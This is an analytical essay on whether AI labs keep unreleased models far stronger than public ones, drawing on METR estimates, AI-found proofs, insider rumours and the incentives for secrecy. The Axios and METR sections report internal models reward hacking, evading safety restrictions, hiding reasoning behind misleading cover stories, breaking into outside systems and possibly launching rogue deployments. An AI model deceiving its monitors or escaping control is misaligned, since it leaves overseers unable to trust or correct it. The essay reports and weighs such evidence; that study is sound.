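If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, a four-month lead in 2026 equals about 7.6 months of progress at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, so the lead could equal anywhere from 6 to 11.2 months. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a speedup of only 1.4 times, which would make the lead equal to 5.6 months.

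Release delays have become shorter since GPT-4, but unreleased models may be just as far ahead of public ones because progress has sped up. Mythos Preview's delay of three and a half months is equivalent to 6.7 months at the earlier pace, almost as long as OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it. This comparison is rough because METR's earlier period starts a year after GPT-4 came out. If labs returned to seven-month delays at the present pace, the lead would be about 17 points, or twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

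Multiplying a lead by 1.9 to account for faster progress makes sense only if the lead was measured in months. For a lead measured in points, like Model 4's, this would count the acceleration twice. Faster progress makes such a lead shorter in months but doesn't make the model better. Model 4's 4.1-point lead took Anthropic about seven weeks at the 2026 pace and would have taken more than three months at the earlier pace.

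Model 4 finished training at most a few weeks after Opus 5.5 went on sale, and a seven-week lead is about what one would expect from the next model in line. A secret breakthrough isn't needed to explain its score. Outsiders can underestimate the pace of progress, however, because they see each model late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who plots only public models can see a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by ordinary growth. The sustained acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

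### What unreleased models have done

One of Anthropic's internal tests asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, while the model was still closed to the public. The speedup therefore grew from about 1.6 doublings to 5.7 in eleven months.

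The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are more famous. Four of them bear on the hidden lead.

| Result | Date | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths | 5 October | An internal Anthropic model; two researchers simplified and strengthened the proof |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | OpenAI's AI |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | 2 December | Agents running an internal version of Gemini 4, with a mathematician as guide |
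| Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 4 December | An internal OpenAI model |

A model inside Anthropic produced the original proof behind *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), according to a note by Vassilevska Williams. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP (all-pairs shortest paths) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had widely assumed that no algorithm could do substantially better than n² steps for a list of n numbers, or n³ for a network of n points. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The result has no practical use yet, since it would save only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, but it refutes two assumptions on which a large body of theory rested.

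The Yang–Mills proof establishes that the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The five outside experts who accepted it titled their report *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), crediting the company rather than a particular model. The result shows what OpenAI could do with all its resources, but it is weaker evidence of how one unreleased model compares with one public model.

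The number theory result raises a different problem, which is that the unreleased model behind it may not have been far ahead of public ones. The result concerns the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of class groups. These groups measure how far a number system is from having unique prime factorisation. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Google DeepMind's agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. Several versions of Gemini 4 were already public by then. The internal version might have been much better than those, or nearly the same model with different settings.

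The topology result is the clearest case of an unreleased model doing something extraordinary. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers in which an internal OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched continuously, but never smoothly, into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The model proved the main result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof leaves no doubt about the model's ability, but it is much harder to tell whether a public model could have found it with the same resources.

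### A better model or more computing

A lab can get better results than its customers by using a better model, or by running the same model for longer and in more copies. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. He thinks the companies could therefore do much more even with identical models.

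Repeated attempts show why this matters. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. If n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An unreleased model can look further ahead of a public one than it is if the lab gives it many more attempts. Suppose the public model has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, and the unreleased model has a 1% chance. A customer who runs the public model once will almost certainly fail, while a lab that runs the unreleased model 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. Most of that difference comes from the number of attempts, because the public model would also have a 63% chance of success if someone ran it 1,000 times.

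A model's repeated attempts aren't fully independent, since it tends to repeat its mistakes, and a model that lacks a necessary idea may never find it. Making many attempts also requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Proof checkers such as Lean can do this in mathematics, and tests can do it for software. In most other fields, somebody would have to read all the answers. This is one reason impressive proofs are a poor guide to an unreleased model's abilities in other fields.

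The best check so far on how much the model itself matters comes from work on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had looked for decades for a deterministic algorithm that finds one in linear time, meaning in time proportional to the size of the network. Khanna, Putterman and Song posted such an algorithm on 23 November 2026. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

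Three academics got a major result from GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, less than two months after an internal Anthropic model produced the 3SUM proof. An AI that solves a famous open problem is therefore no longer necessarily an unreleased one. This doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the problems differ, and OpenAI's internal model may well be better than Astra at topology. A proper test would give a public model the same problem, tools and computing budget as the internal model, and have it try before the published proof could enter its training data.

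Using more computing power also affects how useful a model seems to its users. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their speedup from internal models at about 12 times. In June the figure for Mythos 5 was about 5, according to 新智元. This increase doesn't by itself show that Model 4 was far better, because staff had also changed how they worked. They had moved from supervising one copy of Claude to directing many at once, and some gave ten research ideas to a group of agents to see which would work. Customers can work this way too, if they can afford it. On coding benchmarks, Model 4 read an average of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for each task and wrote about 94,000.

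A lead can also come from using more computing power in training. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that the jump at Mythos Preview might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. A lab with this kind of lead does have a better model, but a rival can match it more easily than a secret method, because the rival only has to spend as much.

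### Whether a lead has spanned a level

GPT-4's seven-month lead is the longest that is well documented. It was perhaps also the largest in quality, since GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom on the bar exam and GPT-4 near the top. Yet both models belong at the same level on Google DeepMind's AGI scale. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI in September 2023, six months after GPT-4 came out, and GPT-3.5 hardly deserved a different rating. GPT-4 was far better at passing exams, but both models fell short of skilled adults at most tasks.

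The leads measured in 2026 are smaller in calendar time. Opus 5.5 scored 2 AECI points more than Mythos 5.1, and in the system card Anthropic judged it "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 in AI research and only modestly different in biology. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 is about twice as large. People who use both every day would probably notice a gap of that size, but it is unlikely to be the difference between a model that falls short of most skilled adults and one that beats them.

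Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Epoch AI's index gives the same models 126 and 150 points, so each index point corresponded to about 1.25 percentage points on the AGI scale. If AECI points are worth about the same and the relationship still holds, Model 4's lead would be about 5 percentage points. Even the 8.5 points implied by the Mythos delay would be about 11 percentage points. These estimates are rough and provide little evidence about abilities that the index doesn't test, such as long-term memory.

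Even a small gain could lift Model 4 over a threshold that Opus 5.5 narrowly missed, as with the imaginary model rated on ten abilities. A lab could then truthfully call its unreleased model "a level higher" after seven weeks of ordinary progress.

Scales based on kinds of work don't measure the gap any more clearly. The internal model behind the exotic spheres result would surely qualify as an innovator on OpenAI's five-stage scale, and so would GPT-6.2 Astra because of the spanning-tree algorithm. Both public and unreleased models still seem unable to reach the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Anthropic wrote in September that Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and researchers METR interviewed reported only early signs of AI independently contributing to the core of model training.

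It is less clear whether AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, at which a lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that a lack of ideas and computing power now held up the work, and that writing code never did. A lab in that position might well prefer to keep its AI. But it would probably make much the same choice with Opus 5.5, the public model, as with Model 4, so if AI has reached the milestone, the public model may have reached it too.

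## Rumours and insider claims about hidden AGI

The measured leads are a few months at most, but people inside the labs, and others who claim to know insiders, have hinted at much longer ones. Rumours of hidden AGI have circulated about once a year since 2023, and enough time has passed to check the older ones.

### The rumours of 2023

On 18 September 2023 an anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples claimed that AGI had "been achieved internally", meaning at OpenAI. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, most people didn't believe it. Some gave the account a little credit because it had predicted GPT-4's release date and had mentioned an OpenAI project called Gobi months before the press did. A week later Sam Altman repeated the sentence in a Reddit comment. The comment spread quickly, and he edited it to say he was just "memeing".

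Jorterder (2023), in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, looked into the Jimmy Apples account and concluded that a credible insider ran it. A commenter replied that the account deleted its posts every few months, so nobody could count its misses, and compared its record to a trick sports fans use on Twitter. Someone who posts twenty possible launch dates and later deletes nineteen will seem to have known the right one. The commenter also mentioned a prediction that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion weights.

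OpenAI's later products make the September claim very hard to believe. GPT-5 came out almost two years after the post and scored 57% on the AGI test of Hendrycks and colleagues. If OpenAI had an AGI in 2023, it then sold much weaker models for two years while its competitors caught up.

The Q* episode had more substance. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within a week. Reuters reported that shortly before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It also reported that some staff saw a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") as a possible breakthrough towards AGI. The Verge's source said the board had never received such a letter. Even in the Reuters account, the system solved mathematics problems only at the level of schoolchildren, though the researchers were excited that it solved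 them reliably.

Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. That September, the company released the result as o1, its first "reasoning model". OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. The leak had pointed to a real and important advance about ten months before the public could use it. But o1 was not an AGI, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later.

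### January 2025

The next rumours started while OpenAI was testing o3, the successor to o1. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reports that OpenAI employees had been posting teasers, which some fans took as signs that the company had reached AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train better reasoning models, which could then produce better data. He thought OpenAI might already have crossed the threshold into recursive self-improvement, and that o4 or o5 would be able to automate the rest of AI research.

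On 20 January Altman replied, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He told fans to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, had already written that many research problems remained unsolved. Altman had contributed to the excitement earlier that month by writing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

His denial held up. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and GPT-5, which followed in August, had a time horizon of only about two hours. METR's interviews at Anthropic showed that Branwen was right to expect AI to speed up research but much too early in expecting AI to automate it.

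### Secret models and leaked names in 2026

By 2026 the rumours were more often about particular models, and some were easy to check. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in a 186-page risk report, but Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) presented it as a secret. 凤凰网's *Anthropic单季收入破百亿，比Mythos 5还强的模型又曝光* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Model 2 was about 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. That lead is less than three weeks of progress at the 2026 pace.

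The gap was wider on CoBench, an internal Anthropic test built from 449 real problems in the company's research and development. The model gets the code and documents from a past date and has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would need to score at least 85%. The company had no plans to release Model 2, although staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. A rumour that Anthropic was keeping its best model for itself would therefore have been true in August, although that model was a modest improvement.

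In the autumn, leaks pointed to a GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and a Claude Fable 5.5 from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November GPT-6.2 Astra was out, and Anthropic's new model was Fable 5.2 rather than 5.5. Both models were ordinary successors to public ones, and they tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### The Axios report

The most serious insider testimony so far appeared on 24 November 2026 in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

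According to the sources, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. They said the models had improved rapidly at reasoning in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. People in and around the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted training to stop.

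Mills describes two technical reasons for the alarm. First, more capable models get better at cheating their way to high scores in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning models write out before they act, but sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

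Mills reports no source claiming that either company had an AGI. She writes that internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, a threshold close to the definition of superintelligence. The article includes no test scores for the hidden models and no estimate of their lead in months. It doesn't break down the two dozen sources by company or job, and some worked at neither company.

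OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the answers Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models.

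METR's figures put Anthropic's best finished model in early October only 4.1 AECI points ahead of the best public one, which is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". Anthropic may have trained a much better model in the following weeks. The sources may also have been using strong words for a lead of the usual size, or describing what the models can do with far more computing power than customers buy. Mills's public evidence for the hidden models' strength consists of mathematical proofs and security incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened in July, so it is weak evidence about models that shocked researchers in the autumn.

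### What sceptics replied

Gary Marcus took the report more seriously than his reputation might suggest. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that some of it might be public relations but some seemed to reflect genuine fear. He called "powerful" a rather vague word and thought the real issue was whether anyone could control models with internet access. On that view, the employees could be right about the danger even if the hidden models were only slightly more capable than the public ones.

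A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) complained that before every major launch, companies call the next model too dangerous to release. This suspicion predates the Axios report. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued in September that insiders who warn of extinction are also presenting their own work as supremely important and worthy of huge investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar case in October.

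Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the charge that the fear of AI is invented. He argued that the leaders of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that experts with nothing to sell were just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is a good answer to that charge, but it does much less to support a claim about a particular hidden model, because an academic who has never used the model can't confirm what it does.

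Parekh (2026), in *AI*, offered a different devil's advocate reading, in which publicising these worries may be the next best way to slow the industry down, given that no government is forcing it to. A source with that aim could be sincere and still choose the most alarming examples.

### How to weigh an insider's claim

The reliability of an insider claim depends largely on what the speaker can see. A researcher who tests a model every day knows more than a colleague who has watched a demonstration, and the person behind an anonymous account may have seen nothing. Even someone who has used a model directly may credit it with results that came from extra computing. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a customer on a $200 monthly plan could use in the same period.

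Speakers' interests matter too, and they can conflict. A rumour of AGI can help a company raise money, recruit researchers and sell shares, and fear of AI can lead to regulation that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, five days before the Axios report, so employees with shares had a reason to make the company's technology sound impressive. But a report that the company might never be able to sell its best models could also lower the share price. Denials need the same scrutiny. When Altman lowered expectations in January 2025, he also made o3 less likely to disappoint people.

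It also helps to ask what the speaker would lose if the claim were false. Jimmy Apples risked almost nothing, and Altman only had to edit his Reddit comment. An employee who talks to a reporter may lose their job whether the information is true or false, so their willingness to talk suggests sincerity more than accuracy. A false statement of fact in a share prospectus is much riskier for the company, because investors can sue over it. Warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence than they look, however, because a company is more likely to get into trouble for omitting a risk than for exaggerating one. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one such warning from Anthropic, that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

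Leakers have been fairly accurate about the existence of projects and models, such as Q* and GPT-6.2 Astra, but they were wrong about AGI in 2023 and 2025. Three episodes are too few to calculate a reliable success rate, but they show that rumours of AGI appear readily even when no lab has it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a rumour should change a probability. Let H be the claim that some lab has an unreleased AGI, by a definition fixed in advance, and let E be the appearance of a rumour to that effect during a given year. Then

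P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose that H has a probability of 5% before the rumour. Suppose also that a rumour is certain to appear if a lab has an AGI, and has a 50% chance of appearing if none does. The result is

(1 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 9.5%.

The rumour is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so hearing it raises the probability of the claim from 5% to just under 10%. The 5% is only an illustration. The 50% chance of hearing the rumour if the claim is false may be too low, given how often these rumours have appeared, and a higher figure would make the rumour even weaker evidence.

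The calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and the rumour multiplies them by 2, giving 2 to 19. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratios below are rough judgements, but they show what evidence would change a sceptic's mind.

| Evidence that a lab has an unreleased AGI | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
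|---|---|---|
| An anonymous post with no details | 2 | 9.5% |
| A named researcher with direct access gives the model, the date and the test results | 5 | 21% |
| The company states as a fact in a share prospectus that a model meets a published definition of AGI | 20 | 51% |
| Independent testers confirm it with private questions and a human comparison group | 100 | 84% |

More witnesses strengthen a claim only if they have separate knowledge. A thousand accounts repeating one post add no evidence. Colleagues use the same models and hear the same arguments, so they can all make the same mistake. If 24 colleagues were treated as independent, and each doubled the odds that a claim was true, together they would multiply the odds by almost 17 million, making any claim they all believed nearly certain.

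Mills's article is some evidence against a hidden superintelligence, because people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter would probably have mentioned one. Suppose a reader had given a 5% probability to a hidden superintelligence before reading the article. If Mills's statement that no internal model had reached that point was five times as likely without a hidden superintelligence as with one, the odds fall from 1:19 to 1:95, and the probability drops to about 1%. The article also supports the weaker claim that the labs' internal lead had recently grown, though it is hard to say how strongly without scores.

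A result that outsiders can check is much stronger evidence than any of this testimony. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, written in the Lean language, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Outsiders can check whether such a proof is correct without trusting the company.

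The proof is extremely strong evidence that Anthropic had an unreleased system capable of extraordinary mathematics with an expert's help. It is much weaker evidence that the system was an AGI, because a model that excelled only at mathematics might also have found the proof.

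## Whether a lab could keep a much stronger system secret

The insiders who talk to reporters don't give scores, and the best measurements of unreleased models come from one company. People who suspect a much larger lead therefore tend to argue from incentives. Their argument has four premises:

1. A lab gains more by keeping its best model for its own research than by selling it.
2. The lab can afford to go without the sales.
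3. Its staff, suppliers and rivals won't give the secret away.
4. Outsiders who look for signs of the model won't find any.

They conclude that a lab could well have a system far stronger than anything public. This doesn't follow even if every premise is true, because the premises describe what a lab would do with such a system and don't show that anyone has built one. But they do affect how much the lack of public evidence matters. It means very little if a lab would want to hide a much stronger model and could do so easily, but it counts against such a model's existence if hiding one would be expensive or difficult.

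### What a lab gains by keeping a model

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. One question was whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

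The interviewees' reasons are more informative than the totals.

| Reason | Expected effect | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would help competitors | Keep it internal | 12 |
| Customers would use up scarce computing power | Keep it internal | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse the model | Keep it internal | 6 |
| Labs need revenue and investment | Release it | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Release it | 7 |
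| Some companies' business or culture favours openness | Release it | 6 |
| Customers can find uses that the lab can't | Release it | 4 |
| The secret would get out anyway | Release it | 3 |

These answers are not a representative survey of the field. The researchers invited 182 people, recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Even a random sample of 20 would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

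Field and colleagues told interviewees to think of AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Labs were selling such models by late 2026, when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The half of interviewees who expected secrecy were wrong about these first models. They may still be right about a model that can run a research programme on its own, which is probably what many of them had in mind.

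One former lab researcher argued that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. That would be an excellent return, but a lab also has to consider what customers would pay for the same computing power. Selling a model doesn't stop the lab from using it, either. Let R be the extra revenue from releasing the new model, C the research value of the computing power that customers would use, and A the value of the advantage the lab would lose because rivals could use or copy the model. Ignoring safety, it pays to keep the model internal if

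C + A > R.

R is only the extra revenue from releasing the new model, because the lab can keep selling its older one. Suppose C + A is $5 billion over six months. While the older model is the best on the market, releasing the new one might add only $3 billion in sales, so the lab keeps it secret. If a rival then launches something better and customers start to leave, releasing the hidden model might add $10 billion, so the lab should do it. Hiding a strong model therefore costs a lab much more once a rival overtakes its public model.

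Fear of copying gives labs a reason to keep a strong model secret. A rival with access to a public model can improve its own model by training it on the public model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Keeping a model internal prevents this.

Safety is also a reason to keep a model internal, but a weaker reason to hide that it exists. Companies that hold back a model because it is dangerous often want people to know. Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview when it restricted the model, and OpenAI's safety chief explained why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company has much more reason to say nothing if it wants a private research advantage.

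Governments can hold models back too. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes how US export controls cut off access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. Selected partners regained access on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls four days later, after private negotiations with Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. In such cases the lab may have the strongest model without having chosen to keep it secret, but the government knows about it. Field and colleagues note that their interviewees generally used the term internal models for those withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies.

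### Whether a lab can afford it

One interviewee, a startup founder, thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because labs had to raise another $20 billion or so every year and investors wanted to see revenue grow. This is a strong reason to doubt that a lab could stop selling its best work altogether. Since November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who will notice if a rival's products overtake its own.

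The objection is much weaker if the lab sells a less capable model than its best one. A doctoral student in the study expected labs to train a large model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The large model might cost too much to run for millions of people anyway. A lab that did this would have both revenue and a private advantage, and it could decide how good a model to sell based on what its competitors offered. Public models would then reflect how strong the competition was and reveal little about the lab's best model.

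This is the most plausible way for a large lead to stay hidden, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have been doing it in early October 2026. Its best finished model was only 4.1 AECI points ahead of the one it was selling, so it was not holding back a vastly better original. No comparable figure exists for OpenAI or Google.

### Leaks, staff and rivals

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each of N people has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, and their decisions are independent. The chance that it lasts t months is

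0.999^(N × t).

A secret shared by 20 people has an 89% chance of lasting six months, compared with 5% for one shared by 500, though these figures depend on a guess about the leak rate. Group size matters because a model speeds up a lab's research only if the researchers use it, so a company that wants a large benefit from a hidden model will usually have to let hundreds of people work with it. That could change if AI agents take over more of the research, since a lab might then need only a few people who know what its best system can do.

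Researchers also change jobs, and California, where most of the leading US labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Someone who leaves can't legally take trade secrets, but will still remember which approaches worked. Staff moves, espionage or independent discovery came up in three of the interviews as reasons that labs would struggle to keep an advantage.

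The existence of unreleased models leaks easily. Q* and GPT-6.2 Astra both leaked before their release, and more than two dozen people spoke to Axios about the models inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Accidents also reveal models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. One of the three models involved was an "internal research test model", according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. According to a follow-up letter, OpenAI had quarantined an internal research model after its own incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. Casar's office was asking about these models in both letters and could not say how good they were. None of these leaks and disclosures included test results that would show a lead of years or rule one out.

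Chips and power are harder to hide than a model's test scores. Suppose a secret training run needs 10^27 operations and each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second. One chip performs about 7.8 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the lab needs nearly 130,000 chips to finish in that time. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips draw about 260 megawatts, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes. Chip suppliers, utilities and local planners would know about a site of that size, and anyone with satellite images could watch it being built.

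However, they wouldn't know what the chips were doing, because a company that already serves millions of customers could use part of its existing data centres for the training run. Physical evidence can put a rough ceiling on how much computing power a lab has, but it can't show whether the lab is training a model or doing ordinary business. It is even less useful for detecting a better training method, which might need no new hardware. A lab would find it very difficult to hide a lead that came from having ten times more computing power than any rival, but a lead that came from a good idea would be much easier to hide.

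Secrecy doesn't preserve a lead if a competitor has the same idea. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months of its release, and OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking sixteen days after Anthropic announced it. These cases may make catching up look easier than it would be with a secret system, because the leading company had announced what was possible and its rivals knew what to look for. But the labs train on similar hardware, read the same published research and hire from the same small group of people, so they tend to have similar ideas at similar times.

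### Google DeepMind's return

If private models gave their owners a large and growing advantage, a company that had fallen behind should find it very hard to catch up. Google DeepMind seemed to have fallen behind in the summer of 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, recalls that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, had argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab because it had lost reinforcement learning staff and allocated its computing power badly. Tadepalli had also dismissed DeepMind as a contender, believing that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead.

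DeepMind then regained the lead within weeks. On 27 October its best public model was still eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. The next day Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, nine points above Google's previous best (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Only selected users had access to Carbon then. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

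On one reading, this is evidence against a large hidden lead. Tadepalli has seen no good explanation of how DeepMind caught up if its internal models were much weaker than its rivals'. DeepMind's results on automating research also look more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. If OpenAI and Anthropic had private systems that made their research several times more productive, the public gap should have widened, but it almost closed.

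Alternatively, the labs' public models may have drawn level while a gap remained between their internal ones. Tadepalli thinks DeepMind is probably still behind on internal models. OpenAI and Anthropic could have held back stronger systems for safety or research while DeepMind released everything it had. Google's enormous computing resources could also have made up for weaker internal models.

The dates support the first reading, though not decisively. In the weeks after Carbon took first place, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and regained the lead by about five points, as we would expect if its next model had been nearly ready. If it had a system years ahead, it could have released something much stronger, although it might have chosen to release a model only strong enough to retake first place. DeepMind's return therefore makes a runaway private lead less likely, but a lead of one model generation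 is still entirely possible.

It also shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a lab. Google almost certainly already had Carbon on 27 October, when public scores placed the company well behind, so its technology did not improve by nine points overnight. Outsiders could misjudge OpenAI or Anthropic in the same way, and Google's example suggests that an error of nine points is realistic.

### What METR saw inside four companies

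Testing the internal models directly would give a much better idea of the gap. The broadest such exercise so far was for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. METR could read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave it private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

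METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

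The agents were very good at work that a computer could check easily, such as rebuilding software, finding security flaws and making programs faster. They could complete projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. They also cheated on some of the longest tasks, so a few runs that looked successful were not. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't keep it running if the company made a serious effort to find it and shut it down.

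These results are strong evidence that none of the four companies had shown METR a superintelligence, because such a system would not be conspicuously poor at strategy. It is less clear whether any of the models was a Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale, because METR didn't compare them with skilled adults across a broad range of abilities.

The exercise had important limits as a check on hidden leads. METR had to rely largely on each company to identify its most capable model. To conceal a better one, a company would also have had to leave it out of the information it provided about internal use, which is harder than not mentioning it but still possible. The four companies did not include any Chinese lab or xAI, which Field and colleagues count among the frontier companies.

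Participating companies could also withdraw secretly at any point before they approved the release of their private information, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Those that stayed could remove or anonymise private details, and METR flagged removals only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. One reader commented on its summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

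METR deliberately left out the information that matters most to the question of a hidden lead. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and its summary doesn't say how far the internal models were ahead of public ones. METR may have had the best view any outsider has ever had of several labs' unreleased models at once, but readers can't tell from its findings which lab was ahead or by how much.

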